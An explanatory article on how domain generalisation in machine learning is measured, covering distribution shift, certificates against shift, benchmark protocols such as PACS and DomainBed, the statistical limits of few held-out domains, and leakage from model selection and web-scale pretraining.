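# Evaluating domain generalisation without unseen domains: the limits of benchmarks and of certificates against distribution shift

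## What is domain generalisation, and what would measuring it mean?

In machine learning, domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from a few settings so that it works in new ones. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, opens with an image classifier that is trained on sketches, cartoons and paintings of dogs, guitars, houses and a few other things, and then has to name the same things in photographs. Only the look of the images changes, not the task or the possible answers, but that can be enough to make a model fail. A smaller change can be enough too. According to *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021), Torralba and Efros found that a classifier trained to recognise people in one photo collection (Caltech-101) scored 99.6% on that collection and 11.8% on another (LabelMe).

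Machine learning researchers first studied the problem in a medical setting. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) wanted to automate the step in blood analysis where a pathologist marks which of a patient's cells are lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Laboratories have many samples already marked by experts, but the measurements vary from patient to patient, so each new patient is a slightly different problem. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet et al., 2013) later introduced the name.

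### Domains and how they differ

A domain is a setting that produces data with its own probability distribution $P$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label. Photographs are one domain and sketches another, and in the blood-sample problem each patient is a domain. Source domains are those whose data the model trains on. An unseen domain is one whose data was not used to train or choose the model. The condition on choosing the model is easy to break. If someone trains many versions of a classifier and keeps the one that does best on photographs, photographs are no longer an unseen domain.

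To score a model $f$ we need a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$, a number that is larger the worse the prediction. The simplest is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss of $f$ on a domain $P$ is its average over everything the domain could produce:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, the expected loss is the error rate. We can't compute it exactly because we don't have the whole distribution, so ordinary training minimises the average loss on the $n$ available examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In domain generalisation, ERM means pooling the data from all source domains and training on them as if they were one dataset.

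In domain adaptation, a related problem, the model gets some data, usually unlabelled, from the domain where it will be used. For example, the sketch-and-cartoon classifier might see a thousand unlabelled photographs before being tested on photographs. In domain generalisation, as defined in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), the model gets no data from that domain. The original blood-sample method does not quite fit this definition, because its classifier uses the new patient's whole unlabelled sample as well as the cell it has to label. The taxonomy in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places the method halfway between adaptation and strict generalisation.

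Two domains can differ in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart:

- The inputs change while the right label for any given input stays the same (covariate shift). A sketch of a dog looks nothing like a photograph of one, but "dog" is correct for both.
- The label frequencies change (label shift). A model that learned to spot a disease in a general clinic moves to a specialist hospital, where far more patients have it, though the sick look the same in both places.
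- The relation of label to input changes (concept shift). The same symptoms can point to one illness in one population and to a different illness in another.

Real domains usually mix these. Blanchard and colleagues let both the inputs and the relation between input and label vary from patient to patient.

### Three meanings of "performance on unseen domains"

The phrase can stand for at least three different quantities, and a model that looks good by one can look bad by another.

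**Loss on one particular new domain.** If $T$ is the distribution of photographs, this loss is $R_T(f)$. A labelled sample of photographs is enough to estimate it, and a few thousand images give a precise estimate, but one that applies only to photographs.

**Average loss over a population of domains.** Blanchard and colleagues assumed that the source domains and all future ones are independent draws from one population $\mu$, a distribution over distributions. For a model that sees only $x$, the average loss is

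$$R_\mu(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The estimate is the mean loss over a sample of domains, and the number of domains limits its precision. If a fixed model's loss has standard deviation $\sigma$ across domains, its mean over $N$ freshly drawn domains has a standard error of at least $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, however many examples each domain supplies. With four domains, the standard error is at least $\sigma/2$. The error bound that Blanchard, Lee and Scott proved for their method also has a term that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

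It is reasonable to treat patients as a random sample from a population. The 2011 experiment used samples from 35 people, 10 for training and 25 for testing. The new method had an error rate of 2.29% on the test patients, only slightly better than the 2.32% from pooling the training data. It is much harder to say what population photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches are a random sample of.

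**Worst loss over an uncertainty set.** An uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is a collection of distributions that someone wants covered, and the quantity is the highest expected loss that any of them gives:

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(f) = \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

($\sup$, the supremum, is the maximum, or the value approached when there is no maximum.) This needs no data from new domains, but it does require deciding what belongs in $\mathcal{U}$ and computing or bounding the supremum, which can be hard when the set is infinite.

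Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, prefers to judge a model by its worst case across domains rather than its average, because people can rarely write down how probable each future domain is, and the integrals needed for the average would usually be intractable even if they could. He concedes that some domains are harder than others and that the hardest one then decides the score, so two models that tie on it get the same score even if one is clearly worse on all the others.

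An example from his thesis shows how far the quantities can come apart. The model has to predict a number $y$ from two measurements. The first, $x_1$, helps to produce $y$: in every domain $y$ equals $x_1$ plus random noise. The second, $x_2$, is a consequence of $y$: it equals $\beta y$ plus noise, and $\beta$ differs between domains. (The noise and $x_1$ all have mean 0 and variance 1.) There are two source domains, with $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$. One option is to ignore $x_2$ and predict $y = x_1$. The other is ERM, which on unlimited data from the two sources settles on roughly $0.18x_1 + 0.054x_2$ and so relies mostly on $x_2$. Working out the expected squared error of each gives:

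| Where the loss is measured | Predict $x_1$ | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two source domains | 1 | 0.18 |
| New domain with $\beta = 12$ | 1 | 0.15 |
| New domain with $\beta = 2$ | 1 | 1.30 |
| Average over a population, $\beta$ uniform from 0 to 30 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Worst case, $\beta$ anywhere from 0 to 30 | 1 | 1.67 |
| New domain with $\beta = -200$ | 1 | 277 |

Over the same range of domains, 0 to 30, ERM is better on average and worse in the worst case. Both rankings are correct. A company that will run a model in hundreds of ordinary places may well care about the average, while someone who will deploy it once, where failure would be serious, has more reason to consider the worst case. If $\beta$ can be any number, the worst-case loss of ERM here is infinite.

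### Why there is no guarantee without an assumption

For any classifier, there is a possible domain in which every label differs from the classifier's answer, making its error rate 100%. No amount of source data can rule this domain out, because none of the data came from it. So no upper bound on the error rate below 100% can hold for all possible domains.

We can rule out unrealistic domains, such as one where a photograph of a dog counts as a guitar because the classifier says it is a dog, by assuming that one fixed rule gives the correct label of every image in every domain. This assumption is weak, because two rules can agree on every sketch and cartoon in the training set and still disagree about photographs. A classifier that labels those photographs correctly under one rule gets them wrong under the other. We therefore also need an assumption that connects the new domain to the old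 ones.

*On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) also starts from the point that generalising to arbitrary domains is impossible. It lists some of the connections researchers have proposed between a new domain and the sources: the new domain comes from the same population as the sources, is a mixture of them, or arises from them by a known family of transformations. The paper's own approach limits how far the new distribution may lie from the old. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call all assumptions of this sort untestable and compare them to scientific theories, which no amount of evidence can prove and which people keep until evidence refutes them. The choice of assumption matters in the example with $\beta$, where dropping $x_2$ because the two source domains disagree about it makes predictions worse in any new domain with $\beta$ between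 about 4 and 29.

### Certificates and two distances

A certificate makes the connecting assumption explicit and puts a number on it. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, write it as a conditional statement. With $P$ for the source distribution,

$$\text{if } \operatorname{dist}(Q, P) \le \rho, \text{ then } \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x), y)] \le C(\rho, P)$$

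The uncertainty set is a ball of radius $\rho$ around the source distribution $P$, so it contains every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of $P$. The certified loss $C(\rho, P)$ bounds the model's loss on all of these distributions, including ones that nobody has collected data from. As $\rho$ grows, the certified loss stays the same or rises, and it may eventually become vacuous, meaning no better than a bound that holds for any model, such as an error rate of at most 100%. The certificate does not show whether photographs lie within $\rho$ of the source data.

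Everything then depends on what "distance" means. Two choices are common.

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of earth and asks for the least average cost of moving one pile into the shape of the other. Mehra and colleagues use the type-2 version, which squares the length of each move before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$W_2(P, Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z_1, z_2)\sim\pi}\,\|z_1 - z_2\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

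Here $\pi$ ranges over all plans for moving $P$ onto $Q$, and $\inf$ takes the lowest cost among them. The user chooses the cost function. Mehra and colleagues assign infinite cost to changing an example's label, so a domain with different label frequencies is infinitely far away and lies outside every ball they use.

The Hellinger distance ignores how far apart the points are and depends only on how much the two distributions overlap. With densities $p$ and $q$,

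$$H(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\int \big(\sqrt{p(z)} - \sqrt{q(z)}\big)^2\,dz}$$

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap.

If one distribution has all its mass at 0 and another has all its mass at 0.1, the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.1, because all the mass moves by that much. The Hellinger distance is 1, its maximum, and would still be 1 if the second point were at 1,000. If instead 99% of the mass stays at 0 and 1% moves to 1,000, the type-2 Wasserstein distance from the original distribution is 100 and the Hellinger distance is about 0.07. So a small Wasserstein ball includes distributions in which all the mass has moved a little, while a small Hellinger ball includes distributions in which the same values occur with slightly different frequencies, or a small share of the mass has moved far away. If no photograph is identical, pixel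 for pixel, to any sketch, the Hellinger distance between the two domains, measured on the raw images, is 1. A Hellinger ball centred on the photographs and large enough to include the sketches would therefore contain every distribution.

### How benchmarks test it

Most published results come from benchmarks, which replace the unseen domains of the future with a few that researchers have already collected. Three benchmarks recur in work on certificates and in criticism of that work. Rotated MNIST, from *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders* (Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues, 2015), uses a standard set of handwritten digits. It has six domains, one for each rotation from 0° to 75° in steps of 15°. PACS, from *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017), has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles (photo,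 art painting, cartoon and sketch). VLCS, which the literature usually credits to *Unbiased Metric Learning* (Fang, Xu and Rockmore, 2013), contains photos of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people from four existing collections (PASCAL VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09). Its domains differ in how people gathered the photos rather than in style.

The usual procedure is to leave out one domain at a time. On PACS, a researcher trains on three of the four styles, tests on the other, repeats this for each style, and normally reports the mean of the four accuracies. Each accuracy estimates the loss on one new domain for a different model, since the training data changes each time. Their mean estimates an average over a population only if the four styles are roughly a random sample of the domains that matter. Zhou and colleagues note that some benchmarks instead report the result on the worst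 held-out domain, which is the worst case over an uncertainty set made up of the test domains.

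## How much can a few held-out domains show?

PACS has about 2,500 images per domain, which is plenty for estimating a model's accuracy on photographs, for example. But when we estimate how the model will do in domains that nobody has collected, each held-out domain counts as one observation, so thousands of images from two domains give us only two observations.

Mehra and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They trained classifiers on the cartoons and sketches in PACS and tested them on the art paintings and photos. Two of their training methods try to make the source domains look alike in representation space, the space of feature vectors that a network computes just before its final classifying layer. Wasserstein matching (WM), the paper's own method, adds the Wasserstein distance between the sources to the training loss. G2DM, an older method, trains extra networks to tell the sources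 apart and trains the classifier's features to fool them. The table gives the accuracies they reported, in per cent, with the mean and standard error worked out from them:

| | Art | Photo | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM | 73.24 | 91.55 | 82.4 | 9.2 |
| G2DM | 75.68 | 89.64 | 82.7 | 7.0 |
| G2DM minus WM | +2.44 | −1.91 | +0.27 | 2.2 |

For two domains, the standard error is half the gap between their scores. If we counted every image as an independent observation, the standard error for WM would be about half a point, but that figure measures only the uncertainty about how the model would do on more paintings and photos like these.

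Collecting more images would not reduce the standard error much, since it cannot fall below $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. For WM, the limited number of images accounts for only about 0.3% of the squared standard error.

Counting related observations as independent is also a common mistake in tests of language models, where many questions may concern one passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34. In the extreme case where scores within a group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation.

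Two scores also give a poor estimate of the spread across domains. Suppose accuracy across domains is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 13 points, as WM's scores suggest. Two random domains would score within 2 points of each other about 9% of the time, and the estimated standard error would then be 1 point or less. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against normal-theory confidence intervals for anything under a few hundred data points. Student's t distribution allows for a poorly estimated spread, and with two observations it gives a 95% interval of 12.7 standard errors either side of the mean. For WM that is 82 ± 116 points, so the two scores do not rule out any average accuracy.

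Comparing two methods is easier, because a domain that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Taking the difference on each domain, as Miller recommends, cuts the standard error of the comparison between G2DM and WM from 11.5 points to 2.2. G2DM's average lead is 0.27 points, about an eighth of that standard error. If differences between methods typically vary this much from domain to domain, a comparison would need around 38 domains for a true lead of one point to equal two standard errors.

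Medical researchers face the same problem with hospitals, but they sometimes have data from enough hospitals to measure how much a model's performance varies. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call a validation study in a single place "only a snapshot". They describe a test of a model that predicts which hospitalised COVID-19 patients will die, using 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average c-statistic (the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived) was 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. The 95% prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so in a new hospital the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

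### How many failing domains can a test miss?

Some users care less about the average than about how often the model fails. Choose a threshold, such as 70% accuracy, and say that a model fails in any domain where it scores below that. If a share $p$ of all domains are failures, the chance that $k$ independently drawn domains include none of them is $(1-p)^k$. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the share of failing domains:

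$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Domains tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the share of failing domains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

WM scored above 70% on both paintings and photos, which is compatible with failing in three quarters of all domains. Even succeeding on all four of four tested domains would be compatible with failing in half of all domains.

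The usual leave-one-out procedure on PACS provides less evidence than the table suggests. Each of the four models is tested on only one unseen domain, so the upper bound on any one model's failure rate is 95%. Pooling the four results requires assuming that all four models have about the same failure rate.

Some datasets have many more domains. Wang and colleagues list several from WILDS, a collection built around shifts that occur in real applications. One has tumour images from 5 hospitals, another has land-use images from 80 combinations of region and year, and a third has animal photos from 323 camera traps. Someone who tested on 59 held-out camera traps and saw no failures could put a 5% upper bound on the failure rate, but only for other similar camera traps.

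All of this assumes that the tested domains are independent random draws from the population where the model will be used. Researchers instead choose domains, such as the PACS styles, that differ in an interesting way and for which they can find images of the same categories. The bound is too pessimistic if the chosen domains are unusually hard, and too optimistic if they are unusually easy. Domains in one benchmark may also resemble each other, in which case each adds less information. If the accuracies on any two of four domains have a correlation of 0.5, the four give as much information about the average as 1.6 independent domains. So the table overstates how much benchmarks can show, even if the held-out domains are really new to the model.

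Testing on held-out domains that resemble the training domains can make a model seem to generalise much better than it does, as an experiment with Chinese characters shows. In *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023) took 100 characters in 280 printed fonts and split the fonts into three domains (standard, distorted and handwriting-style). When they trained with ERM on each pair of domains and tested on the remaining one, accuracy was 90.1%, 91.8% and 99.6%, with a mean of 93.8% and a standard error of 2.9 points. When they trained on all three and tested on scanned handwriting from 720 people, accuracy was 16.4%.

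Much of the drop came from brightness, which is uneven in the handwriting scans and uniform in the printed characters. Converting every image to pure black and white raised accuracy on handwriting to 60.6%. Because all the printed domains had uniform brightness, testing only on them could not have revealed the problem.

### Does distance from the sources predict accuracy?

A held-out domain might show more if we knew how far it was from the sources, because we could then use a model's accuracy on it to estimate the accuracy on other domains at the same distance. Mehra and colleagues tested this idea with WM, G2DM and other methods. They trained models on PACS and on Rotated MNIST, where digits rotated by 0° and 15° were the sources and those rotated by 30° to 75° were the unseen domains.

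To get more domains, they corrupted test images from the sources. They used 12 kinds of corruption on PACS, including noise, blur and changes of contrast, and 9 on Rotated MNIST, including fog, shearing and resizing. They applied each kind at several strengths to produce domains at different distances from the sources. For each domain, they calculated a normalised distance, which is its distance from the sources in representation space divided by the distance from the sources to their nearest fully misclassified version.

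Accuracy fell as distance grew, but it could still differ a lot between domains at the same distance. At a normalised distance of 1.2, G2DM's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90%. These figures nearly match its scores on paintings and photos, so the widest gap seems to come from the benchmark domains rather than the corruptions. Close-up plots in the paper show a smaller variation between unseen domains, of about 5 to 7 points.

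The ranking of the methods also changed with the test domain. On Rotated MNIST, WM did better than the other methods on resized digits but worse on digits with shot noise, which makes images grainy. In the PACS results above, G2DM did best on paintings and WM on photos. A researcher who tested on only one of these domains would have chosen a different method depending on the domain.

Mehra and colleagues say that corruptions are an easy way to make many domains but cover only a small subset of the possible ones. The corrupted images are also all altered source images, so they provide little evidence about domains where the objects or scenes themselves are different. The experiment therefore cannot be used to estimate how much accuracy varies across unseen domains in general. However, a single pair of domains at the same distance with very different accuracies is enough to show that distance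 alone does not determine accuracy.

Changing the source domains can also reorder the methods. Zhang and colleagues trained 18 methods on different pairs of three printed-character domains and tested them on handwritten characters. A method that beat another with one pair sometimes lost to it with a different pair. The order was mostly stable on DomainNet, a large dataset of objects in six styles. Adding the handwriting-style fonts to the other two printed domains helped every method on real handwriting, but adding the standard or the distorted fonts to the other two made ERM and some other methods worse.

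### What did DomainBed find?

By 2020, researchers had published results for more than thirty specialised methods, often using different networks, datasets and ways of choosing the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, an open-source test bed, to compare methods under equal conditions. They ran ERM and eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, including Rotated MNIST, PACS and VLCS. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of training settings and applied three rules for choosing among the resulting models. They repeated the study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

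When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models by accuracy on held-out images from the source domains, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) averaged 67.0% over seven datasets. The best specialised method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. It matches the mean and covariance of the features across sources. The lowest average of any method was 65.5%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules they used to select models. Their ERM also beat the best published results they found, with 85.7% on PACS against 84.5%. They attributed this to a larger network, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and careful tuning, and noted that other methods might gain from the same changes.

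The paper reports ERM's accuracy on PACS as 85.7 ± 0.5. The 0.5 is a standard error over the three repetitions, so it reflects random variation in the settings, the starting weights and the split of the data, but not the choice of domains. The mean combines accuracies of 88.1% on paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photos and 79.1% on sketches. If we treat these four domains as a random sample, the standard error is 4.6 points, about nine times as large.

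DomainBed is good evidence that the specialised methods had no reliable advantage on these datasets once all methods got the same tuning. It is much weaker evidence about other domains, as results on Chinese characters show. CORAL scored 71.6% on handwriting against 60.6% for ERM with 100 characters, but 59.7% against 63.7% with 1,000. IB-ERM, which limits how much information the features carry, beat ERM by 17 points on the smaller set and 8 on the larger.

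ERM has remained hard to beat in other comparisons. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no other training objective significantly outperformed it overall. ERM++, a more heavily tuned version of ERM, came closest, with a non-significant lead of 0.8 points. But pooling the data is provably the wrong choice in some settings. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gives one where the relation between label and input changes from domain to domain, and a model that uses the domain's identity can do strictly better.

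Another objection is that averages hide important differences between domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that neither the average nor the worst loss over test domains is enough, and that researchers should compare the whole spread of losses. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), Eastwood, Robey and colleagues train models to minimise the loss that a chosen share of domains, such as 90%, should stay below. That loss is closer to what many users want to know. But estimating the tail of a distribution takes more observations than estimating its middle, and Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is tight only with many domains.

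### How many source domains does theory ask for?

The number of domains limits training as well as testing. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, assume that source domains and future domains are independent draws from one population $\mu$, as Blanchard and colleagues did. They then bound the average loss on future domains. With $N$ source domains, $m$ examples from each and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ for every model $f$ in the class $\mathcal{F}$ that the training procedure can choose from:

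$$R_\mu(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + 2\big(\mathcal{C}_{N}(\mathcal{F}) + \mathcal{C}_{mN}(\mathcal{F})\big) + \frac{c}{\sqrt{mN}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\hat{R}(f)$ is the average loss on the training data, and $c = 3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2/\delta)}$ depends only on the confidence level. The $\mathcal{C}$ terms are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the models in the class can fit random noise.

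The last term depends on the number of domains, not the number of images. At 95% confidence it equals about $4.4/\sqrt{N}$. With three source domains, as in the usual PACS test, it is 2.6, which makes the bound vacuous because the loss can never exceed 1. It takes 20 domains to bring the term below 1 and nearly 2,000 to bring it down to 0.1, so more images alone cannot make this guarantee useful. Bounds of this kind are usually loose, however, so training a good model may not take 2,000 domains.

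Li and colleagues also bound how far ERM falls short of the best model in the class. For typical classes this gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{mN} + 1/\sqrt{N}$, so the number of domains is again the limiting factor. They argue that a method presented as theoretically better than ERM should either have a faster rate or come with a proof that its models can extrapolate to new domains, which would probably need specific assumptions about how the data arise.

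The same reasoning applies to choosing a model's settings. Accuracy on spare images from the source domains overestimates accuracy on new domains, so Li and colleagues recommend holding out whole source domains instead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that spare images worked better. Li and colleagues attribute that result to noisy tuning of large networks, and repeated the comparison with linear classifiers, which they could tune thoroughly. With features from the larger of two pre-trained networks, holding out whole domains raised accuracy from 38.8% to 45.4% on Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photos, and made almost no difference on VLCS.

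We can't infer the loss in any one domain from a bound on the average. Li and colleagues address this with Cantelli's inequality, which implies that the loss is at most 4.4 standard deviations above the average in at least 95% of domains. Even if we knew that WM's average error rate was exactly 17.6% and its standard deviation across domains exactly 13 points, the inequality would guarantee only that the error rate stays below about 74% in at least 95% of domains.

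Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, bound the share of failing domains directly. They point out that an average error of 25% could come from a model that is always right in three quarters of domains and always wrong in the rest. Because ERM minimises average error, it selects a model with no errors in half the domains and 50% error in the other half over one with 30% error everywhere.

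Their method instead picks the model whose worst error on any source domain is smallest. They assume that some model in the class does reasonably well in every domain, by a margin. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of domains where the chosen model fails is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\,\log^2 N + \log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

The quantity $d$, the domain shattering dimension, is the size of the largest group of domains that the models can split in every possible way. This means that for any subset of the group, the class contains a model that does well on the domains in the subset and fails on the rest. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly enlarged family of domains, so no algorithm could do much better in general.

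This result fits the earlier calculation for a model that had passed on $k$ test domains, where the bound is roughly $3/k$ for large $k$. The $\log(1/\delta)/N$ term corresponds to that bound. The term with $d$ is added because the same domains are used to choose the model, and it can be large when the class of models is flexible and the domains vary a lot.

If all the domains, including the unseen ones, are similar enough by a measure that Dwork and colleagues define, $d$ is only 1, however flexible the models are. But as the printed fonts showed, a few source domains that look alike are not enough to establish that the unseen ones are similar too.

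## Are the held-out domains in benchmarks new, and do they test the right shifts?

The number of held-out domains matters only if they are really unseen and differ from the source domains in ways that can expose a model's weaknesses. Many published results fail at least one condition, and adding more domains of the same kind would not fix that.

### Choosing a model on the test domain

A held-out domain stops being unseen once researchers use it to choose among versions of a model, a practice called oracle selection. They can instead choose by accuracy on images set aside from the source domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that anyone who proposes a method should also specify how to choose the final model.

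Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much oracle selection adds. They used two datasets with six domains each, DomainNet and NICO++ (photos of 60 kinds of object in contexts such as grass, water and autumn). They trained on three domains, tested on the other three, and then swapped the groups. Choosing the settings separately for each test domain raised average accuracy by 0.82 and 0.07 points on the two halves of DomainNet, and by 1.26 and 0.49 points on those of NICO++. These gains are small, but so are the differences between methods in DomainBed, so comparing one method's oracle score with another's ordinary score could reverse their order.

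Papers still report both kinds of score. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports results on DomainBed with oracle selection. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the stricter rule, setting aside 20% of each source domain to choose the model instead of using the test domain.

The stricter rule does not remove all leakage. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can use their knowledge of the test domain to narrow the range of settings before the official search begins. A field can do something similar without anyone breaking a rule, because researchers have tested on the same four PACS styles since 2017 and are more likely to publish and build on methods that did well. Suppose 30 methods are equally good, and their measured accuracies vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points,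 about the figure DomainBed gives for ERM on PACS. The best of the 30 would score about one point above its true accuracy on average, and that advantage would disappear on a style that nobody had used before.

### Does ImageNet pretraining give the answers away?

Most image models in this field start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photos. If such a model is then trained on the paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS and tested on the photos, the photos are not an unseen domain, because the model has already been trained on photos from ImageNet.

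To find out how much this matters, Yu and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ImageNet pretraining and trained it on the source domains in two ways. In linear probing they changed only the final layer, so the model had to rely on the features it learned from ImageNet. In fine-tuning they changed the whole network. The accuracies on PACS, in per cent, were:

| Held-out domain | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch |
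|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 97.7 | 71.8 | 53.8 | 45.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.4 | 86.1 | 80.4 | 77.1 |

Fine-tuning on the other three styles helped a lot with sketches but not with photos. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing did better overall (67.9% against 65.5%). Yu and colleagues also measured how different seven domains in PACS and Office-Home look from ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares two image collections by the features a standard network computes from them. As this distance grew, the advantage of linear probing shrank and then reversed, with one small exception.

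They interpret this as leakage from ImageNet, but also mention another possible explanation, that fine-tuning can damage features that were already good. Under either explanation, a high score on photos is poor evidence that the model learned something general from paintings, cartoons and sketches.

Yu and colleagues recommend starting from either random weights or self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without their labels. With one self-supervised method, MoCo-v2, fine-tuning beat linear probing on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4%. Self-supervised pretraining is only a partial remedy, because MoCo-v2 still learns from the ImageNet photos. Weaker features may also explain why linear probing did worse.

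Their second recommendation is to test each trained model on several domains. When one choice of settings had to work for three test domains instead of one, the gain from oracle selection fell by 35% to 79%.

They then reran ten methods on five datasets with self-supervised pretraining, holding out two domains at a time on DomainNet and NICO++. With the MoCo-v2 network, RSC, which suppresses the strongest features during training, rose from seventh to second. Fishr, which matches the variation of gradients across sources, fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, came first before and after the change.

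Many methods are nearly tied, which makes the changes of rank look larger than they are. In a second new ranking, with a different type of network, the methods in second to sixth place were within 0.2 points of each other. Yu and colleagues also compared each ranking with one from networks trained from scratch, and found a rank correlation of 0.26 for the old ranking and about 0.6 for the two new ones. That favours their protocol, but with only ten methods a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level.

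Pretraining on labelled ImageNet photos remains common. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses it for all its experiments, including those on NICO++, which contains only real photos.

### What happens when the training data is most of the web?

The problem is larger for models that learn from web-scale data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match images with their captions. It can then classify an image without further training by choosing the description, such as "a photo of a dog", that fits it best. CLIP did far better on sketches and paintings than models trained on ImageNet. The web is full of sketches and paintings, so CLIP had probably seen many of them in training, but many researchers took the result as evidence that it generalises to unseen domains.

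Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tried to measure how much of CLIP's success came from having seen such images. They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural (photos and other images with fine texture), renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They used most of those labels to train classifiers to sort the remaining images, and chose thresholds that gave 98% precision on validation data for both natural images and renditions. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

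They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images and tested them on versions of the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

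Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when the training set contained none. The model trained on random images had also seen ambiguous images, which might have helped it. But they probably don't explain the whole gap, since adding renditions alone closed it (third row).

CLIP did generalise somewhat, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of categories. However, a precision of 98% means that around a million of the "natural" images may not have been natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found about the same relative loss with training sets of 4 to 57 million images. They expect it to persist in larger sets, but did not test collections of billions of images.

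### What can "unseen" mean for such a model?

Requiring only that the training data contain no copies of test images is a weak standard. An earlier study by some of the same researchers removed images very similar to those in several test sets, and CLIP still performed well when trained on the rest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then ran their new classifier on the remaining images and found that at least 6.4% of them, or about 11 million, were renditions, so the domain was not new to the model even though the test images were.

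A stricter standard requires the training data to contain nothing from the test domain, but few people can check this for a model trained on most of the web. Separating just two broad domains took thousands of hand-made labels, and many developers do not release their training data.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, suggest looking instead at how well the model learned an image during pretraining. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP's representations of each test image and its correct label matched. They removed images with very low scores, which were often mislabelled, and very high scores, which often contained the label as text. They then split the remaining images in five DomainBed datasets into a well-matched part and a poorly matched part, and fine-tuned CLIP on the source domains as usual.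 CLIPood, the best single method, averaged 84.7% accuracy on the well-matched part and 57.1% on the poorly matched part.

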